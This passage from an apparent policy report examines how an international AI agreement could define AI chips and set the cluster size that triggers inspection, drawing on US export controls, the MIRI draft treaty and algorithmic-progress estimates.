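- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips below a TPP of 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

The density limits make evasion expensive near the top of the range. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 escapes both tiers only if its density is below 1.6, which requires about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon. That is more than three times the area of the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece.

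The next table applies the two tests to several NVIDIA products, using the company's published speeds and the chips' areas. The RTX models are gaming cards and the L4 is a small server card.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | Covered | Covered |
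| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 19.5 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |
| L4 | 1,940 | 64 | 6.6 | Not covered | Covered |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 | 8.7 | Not covered | Covered, with a lighter procedure |
| RTX 4080 | 3,120 | 64 | 8.2 | Not covered | Not covered |

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density is below the 3.2 limit. Two smaller chips for the same market are also just below a limit. The L20 has a density of 3.14, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544 against a limit of 1,600.

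By TPP, the H20 is nearly seven times slower than an H100, but it reads from memory faster, at 4 terabytes a second. With a model that occupies 70 gigabytes, an H20 could produce at most 57 tokens a second for a single user and an H100 at most 48. A definition based on arithmetic speed therefore did not cover a chip that could outperform the H100 at one important task. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China despite the published thresholds, but it reversed that decision in the summer.

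The 2025 text also defines controlled chips in a different way, by presumption. Chip factories and the firms that package chips must presume that an advanced logic chip, roughly one from a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, is a controlled data-centre chip. (A process is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean finer circuits.) An approved designer can rebut the presumption with a data sheet. A factory or approved packager can rebut it by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that most data-centre AI chips use, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

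A transistor count is practical for verification because a factory can estimate it without knowing what the chip is for, by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors that its process fits into a square millimetre. At the H100's density of about 100 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up about 300 square millimetres. But the count is a poor indicator of whether a chip is for AI. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, so showing that a large laptop chip is not AI hardware requires a data sheet.

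On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its rival MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January 2026 by reviewing applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the Bureau seems to have set the limit to fit that chip. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, note that the H20 was previously the most powerful chip Chinese firms could legally buy. They cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful and describe it as well suited to both large-scale training and inference.

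The H200 is still a controlled chip. The Bureau changed only how it handles applications to export it. An agreement could similarly count a wide range of chips but reserve intrusive monitoring for some of them.

Since 19 November 2026, the controls have also covered some uses of chips that never enter China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Since 2009 the Bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new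 control covers the processors in entry 3A090 and related products, above a combined capacity equivalent to about 760 H100s. The control exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media companies show their users. The same chips can therefore need a licence for one use but not for another, so inspecting them cannot show whether a licence is required.

Two lessons carry over to a treaty. First, definitions are slow to correct, even for a government that can change its rules without consulting anyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security took about a year to close the gap that left the A800 uncontrolled. Second, definitions are hard to understand. A commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of experts could fully follow it. The Bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations.

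An export control can work reasonably well if it keeps the best chips out of a country, but a training cap has to account for any hardware that could add up to a large run. By TPP, about 67,000 H20s equal 10,000 H100s, and a treaty that copied the American export-control thresholds would count none of those H20s.

### Counting total capacity

Scher and colleagues try to avoid this problem by not defining AI chips precisely. Their draft first defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on a 28-nanometre process or finer. Within that group, AI chips are specialised chips "designed primarily for AI computations", including GPUs, TPUs and NPUs (neural processing units, the AI circuits found in phones and laptops). The definition may also include hardware designed for other purposes that owners can effectively repurpose. A note in square brackets leaves the precise wording to an annex.

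According to the commentary, "there isn't a bright line" between AI chips and others, so the agreement relies on a cluster's total computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. Inspectors must monitor any cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents if its owner could configure the chips to train or run AI.

The 28-nanometre boundary excludes very little of importance. Chip makers began mass production at 28 nanometres in 2011, and the H100 is made on a far finer process. Google's first TPU, which entered service in 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip and would just fall inside. Slower chips from older processes fall outside, but training a large model would take so many of them that excluding them matters little. The boundary also includes processors for phones, cars, televisions and home routers, so narrowing the scope depends mainly on the words "designed primarily" and "effectively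 repurposed", and on the capacity limit.

Counting capacity removes the incentive to design chips like the H20. A cluster of 67,000 H20s counts as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and splitting a fast chip into several slower ones does not change the total. The measure also keeps working as chips improve, since a chip four times as fast as an H100 counts as four H100-equivalents.

Enough ordinary hardware would also reach the draft's limit. At 48 server CPUs per H100, it would take about 770 CPUs, or around 100 if they were recent models with AI circuits. Ten megawatts' worth of ordinary CPUs comes to about 1,000 H100-equivalents, so nearly every sizeable general-purpose data centre would be subject to monitoring. It is unclear whether the authors intend this. CPUs can run AI models, which satisfies the commentary's wording, but a government could reasonably argue that nobody can "effectively" repurpose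 a web server for large-scale training.

A warehouse storing a thousand recent high-end phones would exceed the draft's limit, even if the phones had never been used. The draft names NPUs as AI chips and adds up the TPP of all chips in one place. The NPU in such a phone performs about 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 280.

A minimum speed per chip would remove most of these cases. An agreement that ignored every chip with a TPP below 1,000 would exclude phones and ordinary server CPUs, which have a TPP of about 330, but would still cover the H20, the L4 and even the L2. A state could try to evade the rule by building chips with a TPP of 990, but it would need 160,000 of them to match 10,000 H100s, along with the extra servers, cables and electricity. A lower minimum makes evasion more expensive, which favours setting it as low as inspectors can manage.

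Scher and colleagues propose giving the head of the agreement's technical body emergency powers to change the training caps, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days. These powers do not cover the definition of an AI chip. The technical body can propose a new definition, but the United States or China can veto it, so either country could preserve a gap in the definition that benefited it.

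### Gaming cards and server processors

A gaming card contains much the same arithmetic circuits as a data-centre chip. By TPP, three RTX 4090s equal one H100. They would be a poor substitute in large-scale training because each has only 24 gigabytes of memory, against 80 for the H100, and exchanges data with other cards at about a fourteenth of the H100's speed. But they are good enough for many smaller training runs and for running models, and people own them in large numbers.

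The American export rule distinguishes gaming chips from data-centre chips partly by how companies market them. As a result, the L4 needs a licence for China, but the RTX 4080, which is 60 per cent faster, doesn't. Exporters can apply this test because the rule concerns what a company sells. Marketing is almost useless for an agreement that limits what owners do, because a laboratory that fills a hall with RTX 4080s has a training cluster regardless of how the chips were marketed.

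Counting graphics cards only when someone gathers them together avoids most of the intrusion on private owners. Scher and colleagues set their limit with this in mind, noting that an individual very rarely owns more than 16 H100-equivalents, or nearly fifty RTX 4090s. They write that if better algorithms made dangerous training possible on widespread consumer computers, it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those machines, and doing so would not be "morally desirable".

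Server CPUs pose the opposite problem, since they are already in data centres and are gaining AI circuits. A recent CPU about a sixth as fast as an H100 has a TPP of about 2,600, higher than the H20's. With 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, its density is about 1.7, which on paper puts it in the lower tier of the American controls. With 1,700 square millimetres it would fall outside that tier, though the difference in area has nothing to do with how useful the CPU is for AI.

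An agreement could require states to declare such CPUs but exempt clusters that lack fast links between servers. Ordinary servers training a model together spend most of their time exchanging results, so the network is a better guide than the processor to whether a hall of CPUs could train one. An inspector can also check the network by looking at the cables and switches.

### Phones, vehicles and weapons

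A billion phones with a TPP of 280 would have the theoretical computing power of about 18 million H100s, roughly as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Nearly all of this capacity is useless for large-scale training because phones exchange data too slowly. Over a mobile connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, a phone would need 37 minutes to send the 28 gigabytes required for each step of training a 7-billion-parameter model. Most phones also couldn't hold a model of that size and its training data in memory.

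A low threshold can cover phones, as one did in US export controls. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists a lesser category of control, dating from October 2022, for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second, a speed many phones exceed. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security made the category eligible for an existing licence exception for consumer communication devices.

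Harack and colleagues, in their Oxford report on verification, also doubt that checks could extend to mobile devices. An inspector can return to a data centre and expect the same racks, but phones, cars and drones move around, change hands and are often out of contact. Some belong to armed forces that would refuse to say where they are. Leaving these devices out does little to weaken a training cap, because a car or drone normally runs a model that its maker trained in a data centre, whose chips would still count.

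The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the technical body to authorise special treatment for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including supervised training runs above the normal cap. For self-driving cars, this provision covers the company that trains the driving software but leaves open whether the processors in the cars are also exempt. A car computer that performs 500 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,000, a quarter of an H100's, so 65 such cars parked together would exceed the draft's limit.

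It makes sense to exempt chips only while they are inside a working device. If the exemption instead covered every chip of a given model, a developer could order 40,000 car computers, mount them in racks with a fast network and match the arithmetic speed of 10,000 H100s without declaring any of them. Factories that make the devices would still hold large numbers of loose chips for short periods, and tracking their production and sale would be the natural way to check for diversion.

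Weapons are harder to cover if the agreement restricts the military use of AI as well as training. The processor in a drone may be slower than the one in a car, and a chip that guides a weapon may be identical to one that stabilises a camera. Inspectors could not tell from counting chips whether a weapon's software selects targets. They would have to examine the weapon and its software, and a definition of AI chips would help little.

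### Chips for inference

Some companies build chips mainly for inference, which means running finished models, but these chips may still be capable of training. A government negotiating a cap on training might ask to exclude them because they are not designed mainly for training.

A typical language model uses about two operations per parameter to process one token during inference. Training starts with the same calculation, called the forward pass, then adds a backward pass, which finds how each parameter should change and takes about four more operations per parameter. Both passes consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so any chip that runs a model quickly already has the main circuits that training needs.

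Training needs more memory than inference. A model with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it tracks changes to the parameters as well as their values, so it needs about 112 gigabytes before counting intermediate results. Training also needs number formats that can represent very small changes, and fast links to combine results from many chips. Designers of inference chips cut back on these features to save money, which makes the chips worse at training.

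Inference chips vary in how much worse they are at training. Amazon sells Inferentia chips for inference and Trainium chips for training. According to Amazon's specifications, Inferentia2 and the first Trainium have the same processor cores, peak speed and amount of memory. The main difference relevant to training is that Trainium has faster links to other chips. An exemption for inference chips based on name or stated purpose would cover Inferentia2 but not Trainium.

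The first chip from Groq, a company that specialises in inference, is a more difficult case. It has a TPP of about 6,000 but only 0.23 gigabytes of memory, all of it on the chip. Holding the 112 gigabytes for the training example would take about 490 of these chips, compared with two H100s. Training on them would be wasteful and would need new software, but a state that had the chips and no alternative might do it anyway. Google's first TPU comes closer to being unable to train models because it worked mainly with 8-bit integers, which are poorly suited to recording the small changes that training makes. Google added support for training in the next version.

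Inference chips' inefficiency at training is weak protection against a determined state. Suppose a country has inference chips with the combined rated speed of 10,000 H100s, and they reach only 10 per cent of that speed in training, compared with perhaps 40 per cent for a good cluster. In 90 days they could still perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. An agreement could count such chips at less than their rated speed, based on laboratory tests of how well they train, but excluding them entirely would rarely be justified.

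Modern training also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Inference chips can produce the attempts while a smaller set of training chips makes the adjustments. The draft classes reinforcement learning as training, so exempting inference chips would let developers run part of a regulated activity on hardware that nobody monitors.

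A full exemption would be safest for chips that physically cannot change a model, such as chips with one model's parameters built permanently into their circuits. Inspectors could confirm this from the design files or by testing samples. If the restriction exists only in the chip's software, the owner might be able to remove it after the inspectors leave.

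## How much computing makes a site covered

Once an agreement defines an AI chip, it must also set how many chips bring a site under inspection. Scher and colleagues, in their draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would cover any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A 2023 US executive order asked companies to report only clusters of about 101,000 H100-equivalents or more. Most of this gap exists because the rules have different purposes. A rule against training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP has to cover much smaller sites than a rule about runs of 10²⁶, and a rule against small research experiments has to cover smaller sites still.

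### From a cap on computation to a limit on hardware

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, separate unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centres. A run leaves little trace once it ends, whereas a data centre stays where it is. An agreement can therefore support a cap on training with a limit on unmonitored hardware, low enough that nobody below it could break the cap in a reasonable time. The two are related by a simple formula:

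time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. At full speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to monitor training runs, in

10²² ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about 7 days. At half speed they would need 15 days. The draft's absolute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them two years at full speed and four at half.

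Scher and colleagues also arrive at 7.3 days and two years, even though they assume 50 per cent utilisation, because they assume the chips train on 8-bit numbers. Half of an H100's 8-bit speed equals its full 16-bit speed. Developers do train large models at 8 bits, so inspectors would be wise to plan on the shorter times.

The next table uses the slower assumption, 16-bit training at half speed. The last column is for a run about the size of the largest known when MIRI published the draft.

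| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 4 months |

Negotiators can also use the formula to work out how many chips a cheat would need to reach the cap in the time they think it would wait. On the same assumptions, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 260 H100s within 90 days, 64 within a year, and 16 within four years. Every hardware limit therefore depends on a guess about how long a cheat would wait. A slow secret project has to stay secret for longer, and its chips age while it runs.

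### What each activity needs

Large training runs need the most hardware, so a rule aimed only at them can have the highest limit. Fine-tuning needs less. In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues set a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. The cap can't prevent people from using those models, but it is meant to prevent large changes to them.

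The 16-chip limit gives this lower cap little protection. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days on the draft's own assumptions, or 146 days on the slower ones. The limit would have to fall to 1.6 chips for cheating to take two years, as it would for a full training run.

Deciding which computation belongs to a training run is also getting harder. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy staff, pre-training, the first and longest stage, made up 90 to 99 per cent of training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also spend heavily on generating artificial training data, on models that grade other models' answers, and on training models to reason. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention using a finished model to write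 training data, so a developer could argue that this computation falls outside the cap.

Inference can need very little hardware. The draft covers only clusters larger than 16 H100s, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues cite as close to the state of the art in August 2025, would fit on a cluster of that size, because its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. Even at a tenth of their rated speed, 16 H100s could produce around 21,000 tokens a second, enough for 2,000 conversations at 10 tokens a second each.

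A size limit can restrict mass deployment, but it can't stop someone from running a dangerous model on a small scale. Baker and colleagues, whose framework covers only large-scale computing, concede that small deployments may also be dangerous.

### Research experiments

Experiments that lead to better training methods often need so little hardware that a size limit barely affects them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated from the original papers the computation and hardware each one took. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older GPUs, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the transformer's main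 steps, took hardware equal to between two and three H100s. ZeRO, which spreads the data needed for training across many chips, took negligible computation but hardware equal to about 50 H100s, because its inventors had to test it on many chips at once.

A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so researchers used more computation than Barnett counted, but they would also have wasted less if they had been short of chips. The hardware used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.1-fold a year, and if that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks a limit at that level might slow research.

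Barnett also considers rationing computation directly, for example at 10²¹ FLOP per researcher or developer per month. A single H100 running at 39 per cent of its rated speed performs that much in a month. Under a hardware limit, an owner can do more computation by running the chips for longer, which a monthly ration prevents. But a ration requires someone to meter the chips, either by allocating time on a central cloud or by building counters into the hardware.

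In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) uses Barnett's figures to examine how governments could check a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Clusters below eight H100s are "effectively undetectable", so most of the paper's 28 mechanisms don't depend on finding them. These mechanisms include whistleblower programmes, interviews with researchers, and automated review of code at known AI companies.

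Cluster size still matters indirectly, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A researcher who wants to be sure of a new method eventually needs a bigger cluster. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code on monitored clusters for methods that are new and relevant to frontier AI. A cheat could then invent a method on a few hidden chips but would risk being caught when using it on a large, declared site. This offers less protection if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, because the research would then need only computing power. Until then, Scher writes, most AI research also needs human experts, who might reveal the work.

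### A company's whole research budget

Some recent proposals restrict how a company divides up its computing power but do not limit the size of a cluster. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all the computing it uses, in GPU-hours. Each entry would record the type of chip, who ran the job and, depending on the job, the model, code or data involved. The company would sort the work into research that improves AI capabilities and everything else, publish each category's share about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, an unrestricted company uses 66 per cent of its computing for capabilities research. Under the proposal, that falls to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers.

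In a stricter example from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, companies would have to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing to outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else.

A rule based on shares of a company's computing has to cover everything the company uses, including small clusters and rented chips, because leaving anything out makes the shares wrong. Dean and Larsen's main worries about evasion include the use of outside computing and the mislabelling of research. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, the error for a company with a million H100-equivalents would be 60,000, more than the 50,000 a 5 per cent allowance would permit for research.

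Limiting the share of computing used for capabilities research also does not limit the total amount. A company that cut this share from 66 to 20 per cent while quadrupling its chips would use about a fifth more computing for capabilities research than before. An agreement meant to slow research in absolute terms would also need to limit chips or GPU-hours.

### The covered-cluster clause

The MIRI draft contains the most detailed size limit so far. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips or a networked cluster with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Combined capacity is the sum of the chips' rated speeds. Chips count as networked if they meet any one of three tests.

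The simplest criterion is location. Chips in the same place count together even if nothing connects them, so a storeroom full of boxed servers is a covered cluster. The draft doesn't define "physically co-located", though one of its examples refers to servers in the same building. An owner and an inspector could disagree about whether chips in separate buildings on one campus count together.

Chips also count together if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI explains that this is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the exchange in each training step takes 9 seconds at 25 gigabits a second, but would take nearly four minutes over a 1-gigabit home connection.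 However, the wording is flawed because the limit applies to the sum of the links, which grows with the number of machines. On a literal reading, fifty unrelated homes, each with one RTX 4090 and a 1-gigabit connection, would exceed both 25 gigabits a second and 16 H100-equivalents.

Finally, chips count together if their owners have networked them to work on the same job, at any speed and over any distance. This test most closely matches what the agreement is meant to prevent, but it is the hardest to apply. An inspector who finds eight chips in an office can't tell by looking whether they are helping to train a model with chips in a thousand other offices, and MIRI acknowledges that an operator could deny the connection.

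Partly for this reason, MIRI added a memory limit in April 2026. A cluster is now also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. The change most affects chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Under the speed limit alone, an owner could keep 107 NVIDIA H20s outside the agreement, but the memory limit reduces that to 13. For the H200, the number falls from 16 to 9. Gaming cards are almost unaffected, since 47 RTX 4090s come just under both limits. Computers whose main processor and graphics processor share memory are harder to classify. Apple has sold a desktop with 512 gigabytes, and three of those would be a covered cluster if shared memory counts.

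Scher and colleagues list several examples of covered clusters. The capacities below come from the makers' published speeds.

| Example in the draft | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building | 24 |
| A group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips | about 30 |
| One NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack | about 180 |
| One Huawei CloudMatrix 384 system | about 300 |

They also list every supercomputer. Two eight-chip H100 servers come to exactly 16 and escape.

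The level of the limit matters to owners because crossing it has heavy consequences. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the state has to place every covered cluster in a declared facility and submit a register of the chips' types, locations and serial numbers. It has to update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and wait for approval. The owner of a large data centre can leave the chips where they are, under monitoring, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move them into somebody else's building and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't regard this as a great burden, since cloud customers already work that way, but it might be one for a hospital or university with three servers.

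### Why 16

The main reason for the 16-H100 threshold comes from the time formula. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could reach the monitored level of 10²² FLOP in a week or two, but would need years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues call the longer run "somewhat impractical" and think that whatever 16 chips can do in a realistic time probably carries little risk if the research ban also holds.

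Cost is another reason. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nobody is likely to exceed the limit by accident.

A still lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that those with 10,000 would probably be fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Even so, they say the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

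By these estimates, the draft prohibits clusters that inspectors might not find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days while drawing only about 1.7 megawatts, a small fraction of what an ordinary data centre uses. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would detect it. The limit of 16 still has some effect, because it makes possessing such a cluster illegal. Chip sellers, technicians and employees then have something specific to report, and an inspector who finds the site doesn't have to prove what it was for.

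Scher and colleagues suggest that states could lower the limit in stages, for example by declaring sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, sites above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller sites after that. Inspectors would start with the sites that are easiest to find and matter most, but owners of smaller clusters would have time to hide them.

### Is 16 too low?

One reader of the proposal objected that the limit was far too strict. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the reader estimated would take 16 H100s at half speed about 1,981 years, rounding the H100's speed up slightly. The reader argued that an agreement could safely allow smaller runs, since even the largest had not caused a catastrophe. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of ten, and the agreement had to keep a hidden cluster at least 50 years away from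 a frontier model, a limit of 64 H100s would be enough.

The reader's arithmetic is right, but the draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the reader's figure. Sixty-four H100s could do a run of that size in a year, or in six months with 8-bit arithmetic. If negotiators accepted the reader's larger run as the cap and kept the four-year wait, the limit would rise to 8,000 chips. The disagreement is about how much training is dangerous, and the chip limit depends on the answer.

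MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for the lower cap because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. Scher and colleagues also wanted a margin for improvements in training methods, which steadily reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. They set the cap only slightly below the computation used for some capable models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Someone who thinks that models of that size are plainly safe has little reason to accept such a cautious cap.

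Memory limits the size of the model that a hidden cluster of 16 H100s can train, in addition to the limit on its speed. Training takes 16 bytes per parameter, so the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters, before counting intermediate results. A developer could store some of the data in ordinary server memory, but training would be slower. Because of the memory limit, the times above somewhat overstate the danger.

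Another reader, by contrast, suggested that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 could perform that in little more than a day. No inspectorate could enforce a limit that low, so the reader concluded that negotiators should start from what they can enforce and build the rest of the plan around it. The MIRI draft addresses this possibility with a separate ban on research, which is meant to keep anyone from discovering such an efficient method.

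### Higher limits

Baker and colleagues suggest a much higher threshold. They define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and suggest that a practical regime might cover only clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. They deliberately avoid an exact number because no particular size is special, since a slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time. They also warn against defining the limit by today's best chips, because consumers may own equally powerful ones in future.

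The worry about intruding on consumer hardware arises because 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. Inspectors checking every group of a few dozen AI chips would also have to make sure nobody was secretly collecting gaming cards. The MIRI draft leaves inspectors with this difficulty, which Baker and colleagues avoid.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set an even higher threshold. It required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with links above 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The order didn't specify the precision, so about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision would also have reached the threshold. It also required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which a cluster of the minimum reportable size would complete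 in about 12 days at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes thresholds like these as a way to pick out the models that deserve closer scrutiny. A high limit works for that purpose because the American government wanted to hear from only a few leading developers, who had little reason to hide a data centre from it. A treaty between rivals may need a lower limit, since it has to allow for a state that is trying to cheat.

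The next table compares each limit with the MIRI draft's cap, assuming 16-bit training at half speed. It includes the American export rule of November 2026 on renting out chips.

| Limit | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Duty above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 | 4 years | Declaration and continuous monitoring |
| US rule on remote access | about 760 | 31 days | Export licence |
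| Baker and colleagues | thousands (here 5,000) | 5 days | Full verification |
| Executive Order 14110 | about 101,000 | 6 hours | Report to the government |

The higher limits would be useless for enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a developer could exceed the cap in days on a cluster that didn't have to be declared. If the cap were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a limit of 5,000 chips would be reasonable, because that many chips would take more than six years to reach it.

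### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors also start from the amount of material a violation would require. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA pairs each amount with a detection time. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because these materials are close to usable in a weapon. The goal is three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The time formula can be used to set similar goals for chips. If 1,000 missing H100s could break the cap in 23 days, a register that the state updates every 90 days is too slow to catch them. If only 16 are missing, a yearly check would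 be enough.

The comparison with plutonium fails in one important way, because a small cluster will eventually reach any total, while a kilogram of plutonium never becomes 8 kilograms. MIRI wants its halt to last for decades if necessary. Sixteen H100s at half speed would perform 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ten years, well over the cap, if their owner could keep them working for that long.

Nuclear inspection also begins below the significant quantity. A state under full IAEA safeguards has to account for almost all its nuclear material, and can ask to exempt no more than a kilogram of plutonium, an eighth of a significant quantity. The significant quantity is used to set how big a diversion inspectors must be able to detect. The MIRI draft uses 16 H100-equivalents for both purposes, which commits inspectors to finding clusters that MIRI itself doubts they can find. An agreement could instead require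 states to declare everything above 16 and ask inspectors to detect a hidden cluster of 260, the number that could break the cap in 90 days.

Even that goal is demanding because so many chips exist. Baker and colleagues point out that a small fraction of all AI computing could go undetected within the measurement error. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plants. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error equals ten significant quantities. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. But the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 18 million H100s, and 1 per cent of those could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. To rule out a hidden cluster of 260 from sales records alone, inspectors would have to account for the world's stock to within 0.0015 per cent.

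## How better algorithms and linked sites change the size limit

A limit of 16 H100s is based on how long those chips, working alone, would take to complete a forbidden training run with 2025 methods. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. Both trends reduce the hardware that a violator needs in any one place. An agreement therefore needs a way to lower its size limit, or to count hardware differently, after governments have signed it.

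### The same capability from less computation

Researchers call these improvements "algorithmic progress." *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure it, by the fall in the training computation needed for a fixed capability or by the rise in capability from a fixed amount of computation. A size limit depends mainly on the first, because it determines how small a dangerous cluster can be.

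The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, often rounded to threefold, with a corresponding interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

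Suppose that 16 H100s is the right limit today. At threefold a year, the limit that guards against the same capability three years from now is

16 ÷ 3³ = 16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 of an H100.

Under a limit of 16 H100s, a violator would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could match the result of that run in 54 days. To keep the time at four years, negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 0.6 H100s, which two RTX 4090 gaming cards would exceed.

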